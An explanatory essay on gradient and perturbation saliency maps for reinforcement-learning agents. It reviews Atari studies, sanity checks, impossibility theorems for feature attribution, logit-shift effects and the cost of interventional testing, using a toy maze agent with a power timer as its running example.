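Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, applied gradient methods to four agents playing Breakout and Seaquest. They compared the maps visually, partly by checking whether a highlight appeared on most frames of a video or only on every fourth or fifth. They found plain gradients too noisy to be much use and preferred guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass.

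The power timer has a real counterpart in Seaquest, where the submarine's oxygen runs down and the player must surface before it reaches zero. Rosynski and colleagues report that Grad-CAM, a method that highlights whole regions using a network's internal feature maps, did not highlight either the oxygen bar or the count of collected divers. The method may have missed them, or the agent may not have used them, and the map alone cannot distinguish these cases. Testing the agent with the submarine at the same depth and several different oxygen levels would show whether its behaviour depends on oxygen.

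Atrey and colleagues' survey includes two other claims about oxygen that seem to conflict. Rupprecht and colleagues inferred that their agent had not learned that it needed to surface, and found in further games that it mostly died of suffocation. Nikulin and colleagues reported that their agent's attention moved to the oxygen bar as the bar emptied, and that the submarine then rose. The two groups studied different agents, so both claims may be correct.

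The best argument for gradient maps in Rosynski and colleagues' paper is that they help with debugging. One agent scored a respectable 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest despite programming errors in its network. Separate maps for the value and advantage parts showed strong but chaotic gradients on the value side, which led the researchers to two wrongly connected parts of the network. In another agent, gradients of exactly zero showed that the upper layers were not learning. The maps could be useful here without accurately explaining the agents' decisions, because the researchers could confirm a fault by inspecting the network's code.

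### Randomising the network

An attribution map can look plausible even if it depends only on the input image. Guided backpropagation, for example, tends to highlight edges, and the outlines of ghosts and paddles look like a sensible explanation whatever the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking for this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recomputing the map after each step. If the map barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. Guided backpropagation failed this check on image classifiers. Rosynski and colleagues dispute the criticism for game-playing agents, because guided backpropagation's maps helped them distinguish well-trained agents from badly trained ones.

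Huber and colleagues ran the check on their five perturbation methods, using 1,000 states from each of four games. Most of the maps changed considerably as layers were randomised, but those from Greydanus and colleagues' method depended little on the output layer, which determines the action scores. When Huber and colleagues changed that method's formula to measure only the chosen action, the dependence rose sharply. Replacing the blur with a black patch made little difference, so the weak dependence came from summing over all actions.

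LIME, which divides the screen into patches and scores each one, also did poorly on one of the three similarity measures. That measure compares edges, and LIME's patch boundaries stay the same whatever the network does, so the poor result is probably due more to the measure than to LIME.

The randomisation check is easy to pass. The maze agent's gradient would pass because random weights would change the −0.1 for distance, but it would still miss the timer. The check can detect a map that doesn't depend on the network, but it doesn't test whether a map predicts the effect of any change to the game.

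### Revealing the screen piece by piece

Huber and colleagues also ran a pixel-flipping test in reverse. They started with a completely hidden screen and revealed 84 pixels (about 1.2%) at a time, starting with those the map scored highest. If the map is good, the agent's original output should return quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They hid pixels with black or with random colours, and measured the Q-value, as a stand-in for the state value, and the advantage. These are the averages for Ms. Pacman, where higher is better.

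| Map | Q-value, black | Q-value, random colours | Advantage, black | Advantage, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black patches) | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE (random masks) | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Blurred circles | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black patches did best when the test hid the screen with black, but it scored only 0.54 on the same output when the test used random colours, which was worse than the random maps. Switching to grey patches raised that score to 2.98 but lowered occlusion's performance on the black test to near the random baseline. The same reversal occurred with SARFA. The agent's sensitivity to black patches evidently differs from its sensitivity to random colours, and each map captured the kind of change used to make it.

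The researchers tuned every method on this test, trying 4,918 combinations of settings, so the scores are closer to each method's best than to what a casual user would get. None of the five methods uses gradients. A half-hidden screen is also not a state of the game, so we can learn little from the results about what happens when the power runs out.

### Attention during training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in November 2025, Beylier, Selder and colleagues track how an agent's "attention" moves between objects during training. They add up the saliency on each object in a scene, such as the ball or the bricks, average over 50 fixed sets of frames, and repeat this throughout training. Their main saliency method is layer-wise relevance propagation, and they use plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method to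 check whether the patterns recur.

In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, two algorithms that reuse stored experience, had about 60% of their attention on the bricks. Agents trained with A2C and PPO had about 20% there. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the others played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels, affected none of the agents. It is therefore unlikely that the DQN and QR-DQN agents were simply more sensitive to any change in colour.

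In tests that also varied how much experience the agents stored, DQN agents with small stores directed less attention to the bricks, around 25%, and withstood recolouring better. The effect on robustness was weaker for QR-DQN, so attention to the bricks probably doesn't fully explain the robustness.

A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls, only one of which could earn points. The agents still gave some attention to the worthless ball. When Beylier and colleagues ran 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both, the agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, but they sometimes chased the other one. Swapping the colours of the balls made no difference. These behavioural trials confirmed a flaw in the agent's strategy that the map had suggested.

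The third experiment is less conclusive. Simulated arms learned to press one of four buttons, and seemed to rely more on sensing their own position than on sight. The researchers trained another group with buttons that moved, and these agents paid more attention to the buttons, which shows that training conditions affect attention. Testing whether the original agents were ignoring the buttons would require moving the buttons for those agents.

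SmoothGrad plays a limited role in these tests. Beylier and colleagues average gradients over 20 noisy copies of the input, with σ = 0.1, then take absolute values. They differentiate a hidden layer just before the output rather than the score of the chosen action. The results agreed with the other methods on the main patterns, including DQN's reliance on the bricks, so the recolouring experiment indirectly gives SmoothGrad some support. But agreement between methods doesn't show that they are faithful, because they can miss the same things. For example, plain gradients and SmoothGrad both miss the maze timer's gate.

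None of these studies compares SmoothGrad's scores with the effects of changing game-state variables. The brick-recolouring experiment comes closest, but it changes the bricks' appearance, not the stored state of the wall. It also compares groups of agents rather than predicted and actual effects for a single decision. These studies therefore leave open whether smoothing helps find the variables that drive an agent's decisions.

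The object averages can also understate the importance of discrete state. A variable that matters only near a gate might be salient in just one of the 50 sets of frames, and would then contribute only about 2% to the average. Beylier and colleagues also acknowledge that a list of objects leaves out relationships between them, such as distance.

### Variables that move together

Beylier and colleagues programmed the opponent's paddle in their version of Pong to stay level with the ball, so during training an agent could infer the ball's height equally well from either one. The agents' attention shifted to the opponent's paddle as they learned, but they may have been using it to track the ball rather than the opponent.

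A gradient map can give the ball and paddle separate scores, but only for states where the two are level. Recorded games have the same limitation, because they contain no states where the heights differ. The tester has to create such states by placing the paddle at random heights while the ball stays where it is. If the action scores change, the agent uses the paddle. If they also change when the ball moves and the paddle doesn't, it uses both. An agent that has only seen the two level may behave oddly when they aren't, so results from small displacements are more trustworthy than results from large ones.

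Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, measured how badly gradients can do among variables like these. They studied the effect of actions on state rather than of state on actions, asking which of the variables an agent observes can be influenced by its actions. They used simulated bodies, such as a walking figure and a jointed arm, and added irrelevant variables to the real ones. Some of these imitated the statistics of the real variables, and others drifted as the episode progressed.

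The gradient method trained a network to predict the next state from the present state and action, then ranked the variables by how strongly the prediction changed with the action. With 50 irrelevant variables, the selection had an F1 of only 0.44 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of selected variables that are correct with the share of correct variables that are selected. About half of the selected variables were irrelevant. Random selection would have scored about 0.09 to 0.23, so the gradients contained some information. But an arm trained on the selected variables earned an average return of 5, compared with 925 when trained on exactly the right ones.

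Liu and colleagues attribute the errors to irrelevant variables that vary along with the ones the actions control. Another of their experiments suggests that this explanation is incomplete. When they added a hidden process that influenced both the actions and 12 of the irrelevant variables, the F1 of a method based on statistical dependence dropped from 0.919 to 0.403. The gradient method's F1 dropped only from 0.563 to 0.457, so it was already doing poorly without the hidden process. Differences in the variables' units may have contributed to its low score, since a derivative is larger for a variable measured in smaller units.

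Their method intervenes on the actions. It records 80 runs under an ordinary exploratory policy and 80 with random actions, then tests whether each variable moves differently in the two sets. Randomising the actions breaks any connection between them and a hidden common cause. The average F1 was 0.95 over 12 settings, and still 0.949 with the hidden process. The same logic applies to the opponent's paddle, since one can learn whether a variable matters by setting it independently of whatever usually accompanies it.

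Interventions can also miss effects. The standard version of this test measures how much a variable moves from step to step. Liu and colleagues added six variables whose average level responded to actions but whose movements did not, and the test missed nearly all of them. Measuring the average level as well revealed all six. Someone testing a game-playing agent could similarly miss changes in the scores by recording only the chosen action.

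### Costs, and the case for keeping the maps

Testing action scores usually takes little computation. Trying two alternative values for each of 20 variables in 1,000 states takes 40,000 passes through the network, plus redrawing the screens. Testing return takes more, because every comparison requires continuing the game. Liu and colleagues' 160 runs of 200 steps, 32,000 simulation steps in total, took two to three minutes on one processor core. Large games and slow simulators would take far longer, and random actions may be ruled out on a physical robot.

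Access to the game's state is often a bigger obstacle than computing time. The tester must be able to set the state, which is why Atrey and colleagues used a reimplementation of the games. For original Atari games, researchers have published lists of the memory bytes that hold each object's position, and a tester could try many edits to those bytes with a fast emulator such as the differentiable Atari 2600. A tester without access to the state can sometimes cut and paste parts of the screen, but an image edited by hand is more likely to be one that the game could never draw.

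Testing many variables also produces false alarms. With 100 variables that have no effect and the usual 5% threshold, about five will appear to matter. Liu and colleagues adjust their thresholds for this. Using new episodes to retest the variables that appeared to matter is simpler, and also guards against effects that depend on one unusual game.

Testers can reduce this work by using saliency maps to decide where to start. Atrey and colleagues themselves recommend the maps as an exploratory tool, and without them few people would have thought to change the score display in Amidar. Recordings of ordinary games can narrow down which claims to test. If a claim implies that saliency rises as an enemy approaches, a tester can look for that pattern in the recordings before building an intervention.

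Testing only the variables that an attribution map highlights can miss important ones. If a timer's gradient is always zero, the map gives no reason to test it, although the timer may control everything the agent does. The tests should therefore also include the variables that the game's rules use as switches, such as power, oxygen and lives, and a random sample of the rest.

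## What no attribution method can guarantee

The failures described so far have specific causes, such as noise too narrow to reach the gate or a path through states that never occur, and a better method might avoid any one of them. A more general problem is that two models can have identical scores for every variable and still respond to the same change in opposite ways.

### Three agents with the same attribution

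Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved the best-known result of this kind in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. If a class of models is moderately rich, as neural networks easily are, any complete and linear method can fail to improve on random guessing when someone uses its scores to infer how a model behaves.

The scores of a complete method add up, as before, to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output if there are several baselines. Linearity matters for models that add up a separate function of each variable, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). A linear method scores each of these functions as if the others were absent. Completeness then leaves only one possible score for variable i:

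scoreᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ over the baselines

This formula uses fᵢ only at the input and the baselines. Suppose three agents score approaching the ghost by adding v(t), a function of the timer, to a function of distance that all three share. The baseline has t = 0, and the input has t = 60.

| Agent | v(t) | Timer's score | Change if t falls to 50 | Change if t falls to 0 | Gradient at t = 60 |
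|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.02·ReLU(t) | 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0.02 |
| Peaked | 0.04·ReLU(t) − 0.08·ReLU(t − 45) | 1.2 | +0.4 | −1.2 | −0.04 |
| Gated | 1.2·ReLU(t) − 1.2·ReLU(t − 1) | 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |

Bilodeau and colleagues treat inference from an attribution as a hypothesis test. Here, someone who sees only the attribution scores must decide whether losing ten frames raises or lowers the approach score. Given these scores, any decision rule answers "raises" with some probability p, so it is right about the peaked agent with probability p and about the steady agent with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss, so a different rule can only do better on one agent by doing worse on the other.

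Averaging over baselines doesn't help. Suppose half the baselines have t = 0 and half have t = 30. The steady agent's timer gets an attribution of 0.9, and the peaked agent's gets 0.6. But we can reshape the peaked agent so that v rises to 0.6 at t = 30, climbs more steeply to 1.8 at t = 45 and then falls as before. Its timer then gets 0.9 too, and losing ten frames still raises its score. With more baselines, the function needs more bends, which a network can produce with a few extra ReLU units.

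The construction works only if the baselines lie outside the range of changes being asked about. If we ask what happens when the timer falls to 0, using the baseline t = 0 gives the correct answer for all three agents.

### Methods inside and outside the theorem

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, are complete and linear. Choosing a different path for the integral doesn't change the three agents' scores, because all paths from the baseline to the input give the same result when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable.

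The theorem does not cover plain gradients or SmoothGrad, because they are linear but not complete. For the function 2x, both give a score of 2 at every input, however much the output differs from its baseline value. The last column of the table shows that the plain gradient does distinguish the three agents. The sign of a nonzero derivative always gives the direction in which the output moves when the input change is small enough.

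Ten frames may be too large a change for the gradient to predict, however. Suppose a fourth agent's v has a slope of 0.02 between t = 59 and t = 61, but rises by 0.04 for each frame lost below 59. Its gradient at t = 60 matches the steady agent's and predicts a fall of 0.2 over ten lost frames, but its score rises by 0.34. SmoothGrad would sample both slopes if its noise were wide enough, but it averages the slopes it samples, and very different functions can have the same average.

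A result that does cover plain gradients comes from Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with a class of functions that the model might be. Seeing the model's prediction at one input rules out the functions that disagree there, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions have a lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels:

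R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and the xᵢ are n randomly drawn inputs. (If no function attains the maximum, the smallest upper bound takes its place.)

The gradient is informative for linear functions, because the output and slope at one point determine the whole function, but not for differentiable functions in general. The proof starts with a function that matches the known prediction and fits the random labels as well as possible. Bending this function in a tiny region around the input can give it the required gradient there without changing its values at the sampled points. Functions that match both the prediction and the gradient can therefore fit random labels as well as functions that match only the prediction.

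Günther and colleagues also consider decision trees, whose outputs change only in steps. A zero gradient rules out the trees that have a step exactly at the input, but the remaining class is just as complex. For the power timer, a zero gradient at t = 60 shows only that the gate is not at exactly 60.

Their positive results depend on extra information. Gradients are informative if the model is known to have low slopes and curvature, and SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees. Another option is to guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region. For the maze agent, this could mean guaranteeing that the timer's gradient stays at zero from t = 1 to t = 100, which would also show that the margin is at least 59 frames.

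Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances, current local explanations are "meaningless", and doubt that they could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. These claims go further than their theorem, which concerns what an explanation reveals about the entire function. A gradient can be uninformative in this sense and still correctly predict what happens if the ghost moves one step. The proof also covers only the gradient at a single point, so it doesn't automatically extend to SmoothGrad, which uses gradients at many points.

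### Adding the same amount to every logit

The choice of which output to differentiate causes a separate problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because each exponential gains a factor of e^g that cancels when softmax divides by their sum. But adding g also adds its gradient to the gradient of every logit, and g can be any function of the input.

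Suppose the maze agent's logits are f for approaching and −f for retreating. The table shows the effect of adding 0.1d to both logits when d = 4 and t = 60.

| Quantity | Original agent | Shifted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (approach, retreat) | 0.6, −0.6 | 1.0, −0.2 |
| Probability of approaching | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Distance gradient, approach logit | −0.1 | 0 |
| Distance gradient, retreat logit | 0.1 | 0.2 |
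| Distance gradient, difference between logits | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The two agents have the same action probabilities in every state. Yet someone who differentiated the shifted agent's approach logit would conclude that distance doesn't matter. Subtracting one logit from the other removes g, so the gradient of the difference is the same for both agents. This gradient explains why the agent approaches rather than retreats. With more than two actions, someone has to choose which alternative to compare against, and the answer may depend on that choice.

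The logarithm of an action's probability also escapes the shift. Its gradient, which is the loss gradient in Srinivas and Fleuret's paper with the sign reversed, is

∇ log pᵢ = ∇ℓᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇ℓⱼ

where ℓᵢ is the logit for action i. For the maze agent, this gives −0.046 for distance, which is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by the 0.23 probability of retreating. As the agent becomes more certain, this factor approaches zero, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small irregularities can then dominate the gradient. The logit difference doesn't shrink in this way, though it still gives the timer a score of zero.

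*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the shift in a convolutional image classifier, where it makes the logits depend strongly on one corner of the final pooling layer without changing the output probabilities. Ordinary training doesn't reward a shift for deceiving people, but it can produce one that serves another purpose, such as representing the state value in a Q-network.

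Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why the gradients of trained classifiers often look sensible when they could be arbitrary. They hypothesised that the logits partly describe how typical an image is of each class. They trained 18-layer networks on small images from 100 classes, strengthening this property in one network and weakening it in another. They then replaced the pixels with the lowest attribution scores and measured how well the networks still classified the images. Gradients from the strengthened network identified dispensable pixels better than those from an ordinary network, even when the ordinary network was the one classifying the altered images.

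One network's gradient map explained another network better than that network's own map did. This odd result supports the idea that gradient maps partly describe the images. The strengthened network gave better maps but was less accurate, at 72.20% against 78.01%. A third network, which Srinivas and Fleuret trained with a penalty on large gradients, gave similarly good maps with an accuracy of 76.60%. They advise against using logit gradients for interpretation where possible.

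Some tests on trained models do not support that advice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested attribution methods on models with planted triggers and found that gradient and path methods located the trigger better when explaining logits than probabilities. Raw logits can evidently work well in networks that nobody has tampered with. But the logit difference takes no more computation, so there is little reason to rely on a single logit when explaining a choice between two actions.

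### One ranking for many models

Correlated variables limit attribution in a different way. In the Pong experiment, where the opponent's paddle stayed level with the ball, one agent could learn to follow the ball and another to follow the paddle. Suppose someone wants a single ranking of the variables that applies to every agent trained on this game, and wants it to have three properties:

- It is faithful, which here means that it orders the variables as each agent's attribution scores do.
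- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same for every agent.
- It is complete, which here means that it ranks every pair of variables without ties, not that the scores add up to a total.

If two agents score the ball and the paddle in opposite orders, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both agents. A complete ranking must put one object first, say the ball. If the ranking is stable, it also puts the ball first for the agent that scores the paddle higher, so it isn't faithful to that agent.

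This proof assumes only that two agents disagree, so it doesn't need the variables to be correlated. Correlation makes disagreement more likely because agents that use either variable do equally well in training. Showing that training must produce both kinds of agent requires stronger assumptions. If the data and the training procedure treat two variables interchangeably, a network with their roles swapped is just as likely as the original, so each order comes up half the time unless the scores tie. Variables in a real game are rarely so interchangeable. The ball and paddle differ in size and position on the screen, and training might favour the same one every time. Training several agents from different random weights would show whether the order varies.

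Despite this result, the variables can still be ranked separately for each finished agent, and each ranking can be both faithful and complete. Averaging the scores over many agents gives a stable ranking, with ties where the agents' preferences balance, but it describes the group and may be wrong about the deployed agent. Faithfulness is also measured against the attribution scores without checking whether those scores are right. A ranking that puts the maze timer last is perfectly faithful to the plain gradient, even though changing the timer can reverse the agent's decision.

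*Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the blog for Bank of England staff, reports simulations in which even mild dependence between variables led popular explanation methods to misrank them. In many runs, one or more of the three most influential variables fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while variables with little or no influence rose to the top. But a trained model may not have learned the rule that produced its data, so we can't tell from these rankings alone whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

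### Worst cases and trained agents

The theorem about complete and linear methods proves that attributions can fail, but it doesn't establish how often they do. Training might rarely produce anything like the peaked agent. If every trained agent's approach score stayed the same or rose as the timer rose, a positive timer score would correctly show that losing frames can't raise the approach score. The attribution alone wouldn't guarantee this, because someone would also have to verify that the agents' scores follow this pattern.

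You can also tell the steady and peaked agents apart without an attribution, by setting the timer to 50 and running each agent once. The theorem limits what people can infer from the scores, but they can still learn about the model in other ways. Bilodeau and colleagues make a similar point about tasks such as describing a model's local behaviour, finding features it should not be using, and advising people how to change a decision. They argue that once someone has defined the task precisely, running the model repeatedly can outperform more complicated attribution methods.

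### What direct evaluation costs

For n binary state variables in one game state, checking the effect of each variable alone takes n runs, plus one for the unaltered state. Checking every joint setting of the variables takes 2ⁿ runs.

| Binary variables | Single flips | Pairs of flips | All joint settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

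At 10,000 runs per second, testing every joint setting of 20 binary variables would take less than two minutes, but testing every setting of 50 would take more than 3,500 years. No general shortcut works from the model's outputs alone. If an agent flees for only one combination of 20 flags, its outputs in the other 1,048,575 settings are the same as those of an agent that never flees. Ruling out such an exception requires testing every setting or knowing something about how the agent computes its decision.

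Continuous variables require a further assumption, because the output could do anything between two tested values. If the score changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, testing every two units puts every distance within one unit of a tested value, so the score there differs from the tested score by at most 0.1. This bound fails if the score jumps at an exact threshold. For a whole-number timer, the tester can avoid gaps by trying every value. But testing ten values of each of n variables in every combination takes 10ⁿ runs.

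Many useful questions can be answered without testing every combination of variables. For example, one can estimate how often switching off the power reverses the agent's decision by sampling 1,000 independent states from ordinary play and running the agent with and without power in each. This takes 2,000 runs and estimates the proportion to within about three percentage points, however many variables the game has. If none of the 1,000 decisions reverses, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of such states would show a reversal. This doesn't rule out a reversal in some rare state.

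Assumptions about the model can also reduce the cost. If no more than two variables interact at a time, the output has the form

f = a + Σ bᵢpᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ

where each pᵢ is a bit and the second sum runs over all pairs. For 20 variables, this formula has 211 coefficients, and 211 runs determine them. One run has every bit off, 20 have a single bit on, and 190 have two bits on. The remaining million or so outputs follow from the formula.

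The maze agent with two power-ups satisfies this assumption, because the gate for "either is on" equals p + q − pq. With a third power-up, the gate also contains a term for all three together. The formula fitted to the 211 runs would wrongly predict that the agent flees when all three are on, although each single power-up and each pair makes it chase. Comparing the formula with the agent at a few extra settings can reveal this error. If the game has 20 independent bits, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 20 random settings has all three power-ups on.
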